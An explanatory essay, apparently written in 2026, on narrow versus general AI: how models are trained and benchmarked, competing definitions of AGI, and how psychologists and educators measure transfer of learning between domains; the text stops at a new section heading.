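# Narrow AI without artificial general intelligence, and what counts as transfer of learning between domains

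## Background: specialised AI, general AI and how models learn

People build and use narrow, or specialised, artificial intelligence (AI) for one task or a small family of related tasks. General-purpose models learn from broad data, and people can use them for many unrelated tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a disputed term for AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. Some people think that narrow systems, such as those that help find drugs, are worth building for their own sake and should come before any attempt at AGI. Whether they are right depends partly on how far skill in one domain (a group of tasks that share content and methods) carries over to another, which is an older question in psychology and education.

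Google DeepMind's AlphaFold is a narrow system. It takes the sequence of amino acids in a protein, written as a string of letters, and predicts the three-dimensional shape into which that chain folds. The shape largely determines what the protein does and where a drug molecule could attach to it, so a good prediction can spare a laboratory months of measurement. AlphaFold has no use outside molecular biology, and it cannot summarise an article about a protein whose shape it has predicted. IEEE's *Artificial general intelligence*, a reference entry from an engineering society, lists protein structure prediction as an example of narrow AI, along with translation and game play.

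Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, is a general-purpose language model. People type requests in ordinary language, and the model replies with text or computer code. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that in testing before release the model helped engineers move software they could not otherwise have moved, designed three working electronic devices from scratch and solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. It also formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, writing it in a language that a computer can check step by step.

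### How a model learns

AlphaFold and Claude are both models, which are mathematical functions with a very large number of adjustable settings called parameters. Text and protein sequences are first converted into numbers. The function combines these with its parameters to produce new numbers, which represent, for example, a word or the position of an atom. Training adjusts the parameters until the outputs are good. Programmers write the procedure for adjusting them, but nobody writes down the rules of grammar or protein folding one by one.

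An arithmetic problem can illustrate the stages. A patient needs 300 milligrams of a drug a day, and each tablet contains 75 milligrams. How many tablets should the patient take a day? The answer is four.

Pre-training is the first and broadest stage. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) describes large language models as systems trained to predict subsequent tokens from the text before them. A token is a word or part of one. If a pharmacy textbook contains the tablet problem and its solution, which ends "so the patient takes 4 tablets", the training program gives the model everything up to "takes", and the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The penalty is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. If the model gave "4" a probability of 0.1, the penalty is about 2.3, whereas a probability of 0.8 gives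 a penalty of about 0.22. The program works out which way to move each parameter to reduce the penalty, moves them all slightly, and goes on to the next token.

That procedure, applied to a very large body of text, produces a model with some command of grammar, facts and arithmetic. A model can learn to predict "4" because its parameters carry out something like division, or because it has in effect memorised the passage. The penalty for this token is the same either way. Only the first kind of learning would help with a different dose, and much of the later argument about transfer depends on telling the two apart.

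Fine-tuning follows pre-training and uses much less data. A model that has only been pre-trained continues text, so it may follow the tablet question with another exam question, as textbooks often do. Developers therefore train it further on examples of what they want. In supervised fine-tuning, pharmacists might write thousands of worked answers ("300 divided by 75 is 4, so four tablets"), and the program applies the same kind of penalty to the model's predictions of those answers. Fine-tuning a general-purpose model on the records of one trade is also a common way to make a specialised model.

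Reinforcement learning (RL) does not use worked answers. The model generates, say, eight attempts at the tablet problem, and three of them end in "4". A checking program gives those three a reward of one and the other five a reward of zero. Training then makes the steps that led to reward more likely and the others less likely. Developers need only a way to check the result. This is easy in arithmetic and in programming, where a computer can run the code, but checking whether a drug helps patients requires a clinical trial that takes years. An attempt that reaches "4" by faulty reasoning also gets the same reward as a sound one, unless the checker examines the steps as well.

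Developers use these stages together. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of a general-purpose model, credits the model to work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment (the effort to make a model behave as people intend). AlphaFold also learned by penalty and adjustment, but its training compared its predictions with protein shapes that laboratories had already measured instead of with the next word in a text.

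Developers test a trained model on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. The tablet model, for example, might solve 450 of 500 new dosage problems and score 90%. The problems have to be new because the model may have memorised the answers to any it saw in training. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. Scores this high leave little room for either test to show differences between strong models.

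A high score is harder to interpret. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarises a 2019 argument by the AI researcher François Chollet that benchmarks measure skill, which developers can increase with enough training data without improving a model's general ability to reason. For example, a model might score 90% on dosage problems after training on a million of them. Chollet began the ARC series of tests largely to address this concern, using puzzles that rote practice should not solve. Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3 is therefore more informative than a high score on an ordinary examination, though developers can still train models on similar games.

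An average over many domains can also hide a weak one. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) compared the newest models on 206 tasks from eleven domains, including chip design, law, biology and finance. They ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, first overall, ahead of Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4 Neon, but judged it bad at software engineering. People can give a general-purpose model many kinds of work, but it may not do all of them equally well.

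### Where the terms came from

Ben Goertzel, the AI researcher who did most to spread the term AGI, explains in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that he did not invent it. Around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book about AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Goertzel thought their provisional title, "Real AI", was too controversial, so he asked friends for something better. Shane Legg, who had worked for him, proposed "artificial general intelligence", and the book came out under that title in 2005. Some years later Goertzel learned that Mark Gubrud had already used the phrase in a 1997 article on future technology and its dangers. Gubrud used it for systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, and that could do nearly any industrial or military job that would otherwise need human intelligence.

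"Narrow AI" was used as the opposite of "AGI". The inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil used "strong AI" for roughly what Goertzel now means by AGI. The natural opposite, "weak AI", seemed to Goertzel needlessly insulting to systems such as Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which was strong at chess, so Kurzweil contrasted "strong" with "narrow" instead. Goertzel disliked that pairing too, partly because philosophers already used "strong AI" for a thesis about whether machines that behave as if they have minds really have them. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* traces the popularity of "AGI" to computer scientists frustrated by how narrow their field was. The term therefore expressed both a goal and a complaint about how others were doing AI from the start. Goertzel conceded that "general" is a problematic word, since every real system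 will solve some kinds of problem better than others.

In 2026 people who know the technology well disagree about whether AGI already exists. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) conclude that "by reasonable standards" there are now artificial systems with general intelligence, as quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* Erika Johnson reports in an article for the University of California, where the four scholars worked, that they compare AI with an individual person because nobody expects one human being to know everything or master every field, and they see no reason to ask more of a machine. They sort the evidence into three tiers and judge that language models have passed the first two, adequate conversation and expert work in several fields. The third requires revolutionary discoveries,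 which few humans make either. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in September that he personally believes his company has reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether its new model qualified, according to Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that the field should drop artificial general intelligence as a goal. They say the term has no agreed meaning and that human intelligence is not general, because people are good at the tasks they evolved to do. For example, Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human chess player ever, loses to programs that are not especially hard to write. The paper proposes adaptability as the goal instead, measured by how quickly a system learns new tasks and how wide a range it can learn.

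Much of this disagreement is about which standard to use. Chen and colleagues compare a model with one person, while Goldfeder and colleagues compare a person with the whole space of possible tasks. The two groups could agree on everything Fable 5.2 can and cannot do and still disagree on whether to call it AGI. The case for or against narrow systems therefore cannot rest on whether a model is called AGI.

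### Two questions and how they connect

People can value narrow systems without pursuing AGI. A biologist who relies on AlphaFold, for example, need not have an opinion about AGI. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor develop a view of this kind in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They regard AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and they expect its effects to come through applications and their slow adoption, as those of electricity did. But if the best way to build the next AlphaFold involves a very large general-purpose model, then someone who wants only the specialised system still depends on somebody else having built the general one.

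The second question is what would show that learning in one domain helped in another. A researcher could train one copy of a model on dosage problems and another on an equal amount of unrelated material, then test both on something else, such as finding errors in building plans. If the first copy scored 70% and the second 60%, and the gap persisted over repeated runs, the dosage training would have helped with the building plans. A high score on more dosage problems would show only that the practice worked. A model's breadth alone is much weaker evidence of transfer. Fable 5.2 designs circuits and formalises proofs, but it could have learned each from its own share of the training data, with neither helping the other.

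Transfer of learning affects whether it is cheaper to train specialised systems separately or to adapt them from one broadly trained model. Suppose that training a specialist from scratch on data from its own domain costs *c*, while broad training costs *B* once and adapting the resulting model costs a further *a* per domain. For *n* domains, the separate route costs *nc* and the broad route costs *B* + *na*. If the resulting specialists are equally good, the broad route is cheaper when *n* is greater than *B*/(*c* − *a*). With *B* at 100, *c* at 10 and *a* at 2, it is cheaper for thirteen or more domains. Transfer makes *a* smaller than *c*. Without it, *a* equals *c*, so the broad route is always more expensive, and each domain needs its own data and effort.

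In practice, *B* can be enormous. Axios reports that OpenAI's largest training run so far, for GPT-6 Astra, used more than 100,000 processors. But a laboratory that wants a single specialist need not pay *B* if another company has already done so and sells access, and then even modest transfer may be enough to favour the general model. The sum also leaves out the cost of running the model. Kan and colleagues remark that many tasks already cannot justify the price of Fable 5.2, so a small specialist may be better value for routine work even where a generalist was cheaper to train.

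Researchers disagree about how much transfer there is. Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026) argue in *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* that language models reason in depth only in domains like mathematics and coding, which already have exact concepts and rules. In medicine or law, they argue, developers should first set out such a structure explicitly, for instance as a knowledge graph (a map of facts and the relations between them), then generate practice problems from it and train small specialist models on those problems. Anthropic's report of working electronic devices, eight months later, makes the claim about mathematics and coding look too strong, but it doesn't establish whether the skill in electronics transferred from other domains or came from plenty of text about circuits.

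Even advocates of specialisation rely on some generality. Belova and colleagues would put a small general-purpose model in front of their specialist models. It could divide up a question about a new drug, for example, and send the parts to a legal model and a biochemical one. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that a system usually gains more by concentrating on a narrow task than by spreading its capacity, but they still want it to acquire generic knowledge first and carry that knowledge to new tasks. Both groups differ from the builders of the largest models over how much broad learning a good specialist needs. Evidence of strong transfer would favour broader training for specialists, but it would not by itself show that anyone has to build a system that matches people at most cognitive work.

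## What makes an AI system narrow or general

George Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), shows that a system's breadth and its level of ability are separate dimensions by comparing pocket calculators with the first large language models. Calculators do arithmetic better than any person but can do nothing else, while the early language models wrote poorly, yet people could ask them for almost anything. Level of ability is fairly easy to measure once somebody has chosen a task, but breadth is harder to measure because people first have to settle which tasks count and what a system must do with them.

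Goldfeder and colleagues sort definitions of AGI by these two choices. One axis runs from systems that can already do tasks to systems that can learn to do them. The other is the range of tasks: all tasks, all important tasks, all tasks humans can do, or all important tasks humans can do. The choice between doing and learning can change whether a system counts as general. Suppose a model fails its first ten problems on doses for horses, then reads five worked answers and solves every later problem. It would fail a test of what it can already do but do very well on a test of how quickly it learns.

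### The main definitions

Shane Legg, who suggested the name AGI, and Marcus Hutter gave the most mathematical definition in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). Informally, they take intelligence to be an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula for the universal intelligence of an agent is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summing over every environment μ in E

Here π is the agent, a rule that takes everything observed so far and returns the next action. An environment, μ, is anything that responds to actions with observations and rewards, such as a board game or a maze. E is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it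 on a chosen reference computer. Each extra bit halves the weight 2^(−K(μ)), so simple environments count the most. Legg and Hutter justify this weighting by Occam's razor, arguing that an agent that does not know its environment should prefer the simplest explanation of what it has observed.

Suppose that a guessing game took 3 bits to describe and chess took 10 (the real figures would be much larger). Their weights would be 1/8 and 1/1,024. A program that was perfect at chess and earned no reward in the guessing game would score about 0.001. A crude learner that earned half the reward in the guessing game and none at chess would score 0.0625, 64 times as much. Legg and Hutter likewise rank IBM's Deep Blue below a simple agent that only keeps a table of which actions have led to reward. Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment.

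Goldfeder and colleagues object that this definition stresses ability over adaptability. That seems unfair, since the agent starts with no knowledge of its environment and collects little reward if it learns slowly. They argue more convincingly that no machine with finite resources could do well across so vast a set of tasks. The agent with the highest possible Υ, which Hutter named AIXI, is impossible to compute.

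François Chollet defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skills over some range of tasks, allowing for what its designers built in, how much experience it had and how far it had to generalise. Two models might both score 90% on dosage problems, one after a million practice problems and the other after a hundred. If they started with the same built-in knowledge, Chollet would call the second more intelligent, although they would score the same on an ordinary benchmark.

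Morris, Legg and colleagues at Google DeepMind define levels of AGI by how many non-physical tasks a system can perform and how well it performs them compared with people skilled at each, as Benjamin Todd explains in *Do we already have AGI?* (2026). The tasks include metacognitive ones, such as planning and self-evaluation. A "competent" AGI reaches the 50th percentile of skilled people over a wide range of tasks, an "expert" AGI reaches the 90th, and a superintelligent system outperforms everyone. Even in their 2025 update, the researchers placed current systems at the "emerging" level, below competent.

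In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues count an AI as AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Their list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built by analysing which mental test scores tend to rise and fall together. Ten abilities each count for 10% of the total score: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, visual processing, auditory processing, and speed. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 received full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing long-term memories, because it could not keep learning from new experience. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website still gave only these two scores. Todd expected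 GPT-5.4 to do better, especially on memory, but doubted that it would reach 100%.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most "economically valuable work". Todd argues that AI would meet this standard only if it were good enough that employers preferred it to a person for almost any job.

| Definition | Do or learn | Which tasks count |
|---|---|---|
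| Legg and Hutter | Do, after learning in each environment | Any that a program can describe, with more weight on simple ones |
| Chollet | Learn | A stated range, with people as the reference |
| Morris and colleagues | Mostly do | A wide range of non-physical tasks |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Mostly do | Ten cognitive abilities of a well-educated adult |
| OpenAI's charter | Do | Most economically valuable work |
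| Goldfeder and colleagues | Learn | Anything people can do, plus useful tasks they cannot |

### How weights change the ranking

Suppose system A scores 95, 5 and 5 on three tasks, and system B scores 60 on each. With equal weights, B leads by 60 to 35. If the first task carries 70% of the weight and the others 15% each, A scores 0.7 × 95 + 0.15 × 5 + 0.15 × 5 = 68, and leads by 68 to 60. A overtakes B when the weight on the first task passes about 61%, even though neither system has changed.

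Equal weights depend on how people divide up the tasks, so we can't simply say that they measure generality while other weights measure usefulness to somebody in particular. Suppose the first task is predicting protein shapes, and someone splits it into five tasks, one for each of five protein families. There are now seven tasks, and if A scores 95 on all five new ones, it leads by about 69 to 60 with equal weights. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that weights other than theirs could be reasonable.

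Legg and Hutter's formula has the same difficulty in a less obvious form, because K depends on the reference computer. They point out that changing computers alters K by at most a fixed number of bits, which is small for reasonable machines. But K is in an exponent, so a difference of 20 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) shows that, with a suitable reference computer, an agent's performance in any single environment can almost entirely determine its score. Someone could choose a computer on which chess had the shortest program and put Deep Blue near the top. Legg and Hutter suggested ruling out such choices, for example by using the reference machine with the fewest internal states, but someone still has to choose that rule.

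The total also depends on the rule for combining scores. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) starts from the idea that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every area, and compares models' totals using different exponents in the averaging rule. An exponent of 1 gives the ordinary average, and lower exponents penalise weak areas more. GPT-5's ordinary average on the ten abilities is 57%. With an exponent of one half, which means averaging the square roots of the scores and squaring the result, it falls to about 49%. The geometric mean, which is based on the product of the scores, is zero because one score is zero. A geometric mean would also put B ahead of A, by 60 to about 39, even with 70% of the weight on A's best task.

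Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing the whole profile because a model could score 90% overall and still be unable to retain anything new. That is good advice for comparing systems, though a profile still contains only the abilities somebody chose to list. OpenAI made that choice in its charter with the words "economically valuable", which AI governance specialist Rebecca Johnson calls a value judgement in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here experts disagree*. Goldfeder and colleagues face the same choice with tasks outside the human range, which they count only if the tasks have utility, a term they don't define.

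### Counting requests, and separating autonomy

In *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025) propose calling a system general if users can ask it to perform many tasks, and specialised if it offers few services, however complicated its internal workings. Similarly, a firm that makes one product is specialised even though it needs accountants and sales staff. This definition suits customers and regulators, who can list the services a system offers without understanding its parameters.

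Counting a system's services is difficult because the same use can be described in several ways. El-Mhamdi and colleagues consider a language model that translates messages on a social media platform. Its use could be "social media", "translation" or "next-token prediction", and the choice affects how general the system looks. They lean towards counting the functions in a system's programming interface, but a language model may have only one, which takes text and returns more text. Google's Blaise Agüera y Arcas told Musser that predicting the next word is a special task, because mastering it makes the set of possible requests open-ended. He and Peter Norvig argued on this basis in 2023 that AGI had already arrived. Counting functions would therefore miss most of what people mean by a general language model, and counting requests requires a rule for telling one task from another.

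El-Mhamdi and colleagues also discuss a standard that OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly considered, under which an AI would qualify as AGI if it earned a very large sum. They remark that the programs that place Google's advertisements are probably more general than language models by that standard.

Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025), published by the Future of Life Institute, separates generality from autonomy and intelligence. Its *Executive summary* treats AGI as the combination of high autonomy (independence of action), high generality (breadth of scope) and high intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). AlphaFold is highly competent but neither autonomous nor general. A robot vacuum cleaner has some autonomy but little generality or intelligence, and a chatbot that waits for instructions can be broad and competent without acting much on its own.

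OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous, while Hendrycks and colleagues leave autonomy out of their definition. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) criticises them for not stating whether a system passes if it performs only when prompted. A model that could do any office task on request but never managed a project alone might meet their definition but not OpenAI's.

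In a later chapter, *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, Aguirre requires "full" AGI to perform at the level of top experts in essentially every cognitive task, and to be able to learn new skills and transfer them to new domains. He notes that no human meets this standard. His definition of narrow AI includes a lack of "transfer learning ability". This makes it partly true by definition that narrow systems do not transfer what they learn, so anyone studying whether they do needs a definition of "narrow" that leaves transfer out.

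### Are people general?

Yann LeCun, who co-wrote the paper that proposes the two axes, holds that humans are specialists. He and his co-authors argue that people find walking and seeing easy because evolution prepared them for both, and that they fail to notice the tasks they are hopeless at. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X in December 2025 that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis called brains "extremely general", and Elon Musk agreed with him. According to Goldfeder and colleagues, the argument is that a brain is general in the same sense as a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer), because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data.

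LeCun and his co-authors deny confusing universal intelligence with general intelligence. They define universal intelligence as acting intelligently in all computable environments, and general intelligence in Hassabis's sense as the ability to adapt to any computable task with sufficient resources. They deny that people have either. Even if brains are roughly equivalent to Turing machines, which they doubt, real people have limited time, memory and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

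Arithmetic supports the claim about fractions. Ten yes-or-no inputs have 1,024 possible combinations, so the number of different rules that assign a yes or no to every combination is 2 to the power 1,024, or about 10 to the power 308. No one could learn more than a tiny fraction of them. However, almost all of these rules have no pattern and can only be memorised, so every learner, human or artificial, fails on nearly all of them. Legg and Hutter's weights would give such rules very little influence, so the number of possible rules does not by itself show that people are narrow.

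Hassabis's argument also has a weakness. Given unlimited time and memory, an ordinary laptop can compute anything computable too, and nobody concludes that a laptop is generally intelligent. He needs the empirical claim that people can, in practice, learn an unusually wide range of structured tasks within a lifetime. LeCun could accept much of that claim, since his paper describes people as having an "incredible ability to adapt" within the range for which they evolved.

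Legg and Hutter allowed for LeCun's view in 2007. They noted that much of the human brain processes information from the senses and is thus "quite specialised", and wondered whether people would score much higher on their measure than some learning algorithms. Hassabis elsewhere describes AGI as a system that can do pretty much any cognitive task humans can do. People count as general by that definition, however well they would perform across all possible tasks. LeCun and Hassabis seem to disagree more about which tasks belong in the comparison than about human abilities.

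### Has human-level AI arrived?

The full title of the *Nature* comment by Chen and colleagues includes the words "the evidence is clear". Their evidence is that language models have passed their first two tests, conversation and expert work, when judged against an individual person.

Goldfeder and colleagues object that language alone is not enough. They cite Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's test, in which a machine must enter an unfamiliar kitchen and make a cup of coffee. This is a good test of adaptation in the physical world, but failing it is a poor reason to deny that a system has general cognitive ability, since a paralysed person would fail it too, and Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out motor skills.

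A more serious difficulty is that models' abilities are very uneven. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* finds that the systems tested in 2025 do not meet the strong claim that AI matches a well-educated adult, because parity has to hold across the whole profile of abilities. Todd adds that comparing AI with a random person is not very interesting, because employers hire specialists. He wrote in spring 2026 that models were still worse than almost everyone at managing work that lasted more than a couple of days, navigating visually, and learning from longer experience.

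Some of that list is already out of date. The AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on AGI, reports in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. Astra also needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels in ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales nevertheless told Information Age he was sure there were trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot.

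He may be right, but it's unclear how much such gaps should count. Few people would say that someone with severe amnesia, who cannot store new memories, lacks general intelligence, though the condition makes most jobs impossible. It is therefore reasonable for Chen and colleagues to say that today's models are generally intelligent, and for their critics to say that the models could not replace a typical coworker.

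Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, objects to how AI systems learn. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person and would learn better from far less reading. The first two tests used by Chen and colleagues concern what models can do, so a model could pass them without meeting Bach's standard. Goertzel complained to Musser that Astra lacked a creative spark and did nothing he could not do himself, only faster. Soon after Astra's release, however, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The AGI Society reports that, according to OpenAI, a more capable internal model generated the proposed proof and Astra then formalised and verified it. The proof is therefore more relevant to Goertzel's doubt about AI as a whole than to his doubt about Astra.

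### Methods, models and products

Claims about generality can refer to a method, a trained model or a product. A method is a recipe for training. A model is the set of parameters that one use of the recipe produces. A product is what people can use, including the model's instructions, filters, tools and surrounding software.

DeepMind's AlphaZero shows that a fairly general method can produce narrow models. It learns a board game by playing against itself, given only the rules. DeepMind used the same method for chess, shogi and Go but trained a separate network for each game, and the chess network cannot play Go. Aguirre's table in Keep the Future Human lists MuZero, a successor that also learned Atari games, as general-purpose AI alongside GPT-4, but puts chess programs under narrow AI. Grouping MuZero with GPT-4 makes sense only if the table classifies methods rather than trained models.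 AlphaZero's method is still limited because it needs exact rules that let a computer simulate huge numbers of games, and nobody has such rules for how a new drug will affect a patient.

A language model offered only for translation is the reverse case, a narrow product built on a general model. El-Mhamdi and colleagues would call it specialised as long as users can ask only for translations, which depends on how well the restriction works. If a user can request "a French translation of the answer to this legal question" and receive legal advice, the product is not limited to translation.

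A company might sell the same model to hospitals with instructions to refuse legal questions, and to law firms with instructions to refuse medical ones. A hospital could correctly call its product narrow, while a regulator concerned with what the parameters make possible could correctly call the underlying model general. But the hospital product would not be evidence that developers can make good specialists without broad training.

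Software around a model can also change its measured ability. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two harnesses, which are programs that pass the model its observations and carry out its actions. The standard harness lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The other preserves the model's reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations. At the same "high" reasoning setting, Astra scored 54.8% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the other, at less than half the cost. Its best score with the standard harness at any setting was 62.7%. The model's parameters were the same throughout, so 99.9% is a score for the model and its software together. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports a related complaint from independent researchers that Astra's record scores rely on heavy prompt optimisation.

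Tools can also give a product abilities that the language model inside it lacks. A general-purpose model that cannot predict protein structures could send an amino acid sequence to AlphaFold, receive the predicted shape and explain it to a biologist. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for hiding a weakness behind another strength, as when a search engine makes up for unreliable memory. The biologist may not mind which component predicted the shape, but a researcher studying whether training on language helps with proteins has to test the language model without AlphaFold.

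## What counts as transfer of learning

Transfer of learning is the effect of training on one task or domain (the source) on performance in another (the target), or on the speed of learning it. Measuring it requires a second model, as in the dosage example. This model is a matched control that received other training instead of the source training. If *S* is the target score after source training and *C* is the control's target score, transfer is *S* − *C*. Without that comparison, a language model's score on protein questions would not show whether its training on language had helped, even with AlphaFold switched off.

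Suppose a model scores 40% on a set of legal problems. One copy trains on 10,000 mathematics problems, and its legal score rises to 46%. Another copy trains for just as long on history questions, and its legal score rises to 44%. The transfer from mathematics is 2 points, not 6, because training on history also raised the score by 4 points. Both copies may have gained those 4 points by getting better at reading long questions.

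A gap of 2 points could also be luck. On a test of 500 problems, a score near 45% has a standard error of about 2.2 points, and the difference between two such independent scores has a standard error of about 3.1 points. The test would need about 5,000 problems for a 2-point gap to be twice its standard error. Researchers also have to repeat the training, since training the same way twice produces slightly different models.

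The choice of control depends on what someone wants to know. Payne (1982), in *Conducting Studies of Transfer of Learning*, a guide for the US Air Force, compares student pilots who practised in a simulator with students who did not. That comparison helps an instructor decide whether to use a simulator at all, but it cannot separate the effect of practising the skill from the general effects of doing any activity. Gobet and Sala, in *Cognitive training*, report that effects on distant skills fall to about zero in trials where the control group also had an activity, once they correct for unpublished results. A control trained on 10,000 legal problems would test whether training on mathematics works as well as training on law directly. If that control reached 60%, mathematics would still have helped with law, but the legal problems would have been the better way to train a legal specialist.

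### Immediate success, faster learning and final level

A test given straight after source training can miss a benefit that appears only when the model starts to learn the target. Suppose two copies of a model train on legal problems, and the one that first studied mathematics reaches 60% after 200 problems while the control needs 400. The first copy has learned twice as fast, whatever the two scored at the start. After 10,000 legal problems, both might level off at 75%, so studying mathematics would not have raised the final score. The faster learning is valuable to a developer with only 300 legal problems, but it hardly matters to one with 10,000.

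Payne measures faster learning as a percentage saving:

percent transfer = 100 × (*C* − *X*) / *C*

Here *C* is the average time that control students need to reach a set standard in the aircraft, and *X* is the average for students who trained in the simulator first. If the control students need 10 hours and the simulator students need 5, transfer is 50%. This formula leaves out the time spent in the simulator, so Payne also gives a transfer effectiveness ratio, which divides the flying hours saved by the hours of simulator training. Five simulator hours that save five flying hours give a ratio of 1. If the same saving took 20 simulator hours, percent transfer would still be 50%, but the ratio would fall to 0.25.

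Teachers often care more about later learning than about immediate success. *Efficiency and Innovation in Transfer* describes school superintendents who wanted students to be able to "learn for themselves" after leaving school. The chapter also reports that some scholars find transfer very hard to detect, while others find it everywhere. They may disagree partly because they test for different benefits.

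Transfer can also be negative, which the National Academies' *Transfer* defines as any decline in learning or performance on a second task due to learning an earlier one. The comparison is again with a control, so transfer can be negative even when the score rises. If the mathematics copy had risen from 40% to 42% while the history copy reached 44%, transfer from mathematics would have been −2 points. Negative transfer differs from forgetting, in which training on the target damages what the model had learned from the source.

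### Near and far transfer

Gobet and Sala call transfer near when skills carry over between closely related domains, such as algebra and geometry, and far when the domains are only loosely related, such as algebra and Chinese. It is hard to say in general what makes two domains close. In 1901 the psychologists Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth proposed that transfer depends on how many identical elements two tasks share. The National Academies point out that this explanation is circular if someone infers the shared elements from the transfer itself. Mark Singley and John Anderson avoided this problem by listing the elements in advance. They wrote 107 rules that could simulate work in three text-editing programs, and the overlap in rules predicted how much learning one program helped people learn another.

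Researchers have also meant different things by a change of context. *Task, person, and experiential characteristics drive the transfer of learning* (LaFollette, Frank and colleagues, 2026) notes that "context" often refers to physical surroundings in memory research, such as being underwater or on land, while in education it often refers to how similar the material is. Some studies don't define transfer at all, a problem Dinsmore and colleagues (2014) document in a review of educational research from 2003 to 2009.

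*When and where do we apply what we learn* (2002), by Susan Barnett and Stephen Ceci, sets out a taxonomy for comparing studies of transfer. It has nine dimensions. Three describe the content of transfer: the kind of skill learned (such as a set procedure or a general principle), the change in performance that researchers look for (speed, accuracy or approach), and the demands on memory. Memory demands are low if the test tells people which skill to use, and high if they have to recall it and recognise that it applies. The other six describe context: knowledge domain, physical setting, time elapsed, purpose, social setting and modality (such as writing or speech).

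The table places three cases on these dimensions: pupils who take algebra and then calculus at school, pupils from a chess club who sit an arithmetic test, and a mathematics graduate who goes to work at a law firm.

| Dimension | Algebra to calculus | Chess to arithmetic | Mathematics to legal reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill learned | Procedures for rearranging equations | Perhaps a habit of looking ahead | A principle: check that each step follows |
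| Change in performance | Speed and accuracy | Accuracy | Approach to an argument |
| Memory demands | Low: equations visibly need rearranging | High: nothing in a sum suggests chess | High: a contract does not look like a proof |
| Knowledge domain | Same subject | Game to school subject | Mathematics to law |
| Physical setting | Same classroom | Club to classroom | University to office |
| Time elapsed | Months | Weeks | Years |
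| Purpose | Study to study | Play to study | Study to paid work |
| Social setting | Alone in both | Against an opponent, then alone | Mostly alone, then with colleagues |
| Modality | Written symbols in both | Pieces on a board to written numbers | Symbols to prose and speech |

Algebra to calculus is near transfer on almost every row. The other two cases are both far, but there is no obvious way to rank them. The graduate faces a longer delay and a bigger change of purpose than the chess players, but may have learned something more general. *Brief Strategy Training in Aging* summarises when Barnett and Ceci expect transfer to be most likely: when people apply a deep general principle to a specific task, when the two tasks have similar requirements, and when the new task demands little from memory. On that view, a graduate is much more likely to transfer the skill if a supervisor says "check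 this clause as you would check a proof" than if no one gives a hint.

Barnett and Ceci concluded that estimating a single effect size for far transfer is misguided, because studies differ along so many dimensions. Gobet and Sala argue that researchers on cognitive training should test whether different kinds of training have different effects instead of assuming it, since small studies give varying results by chance alone. Both points can be right, because one average may describe a set of far-transfer studies well and still be weak evidence about combinations of dimensions that nobody has tested.

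Several rows of the table don't apply to a language model, because it has no classroom or colleagues. Purpose and memory demands still matter. For example, a model that answers exam questions about contract law may miss the same legal point halfway through several hours of drafting.

### Effective data transferred

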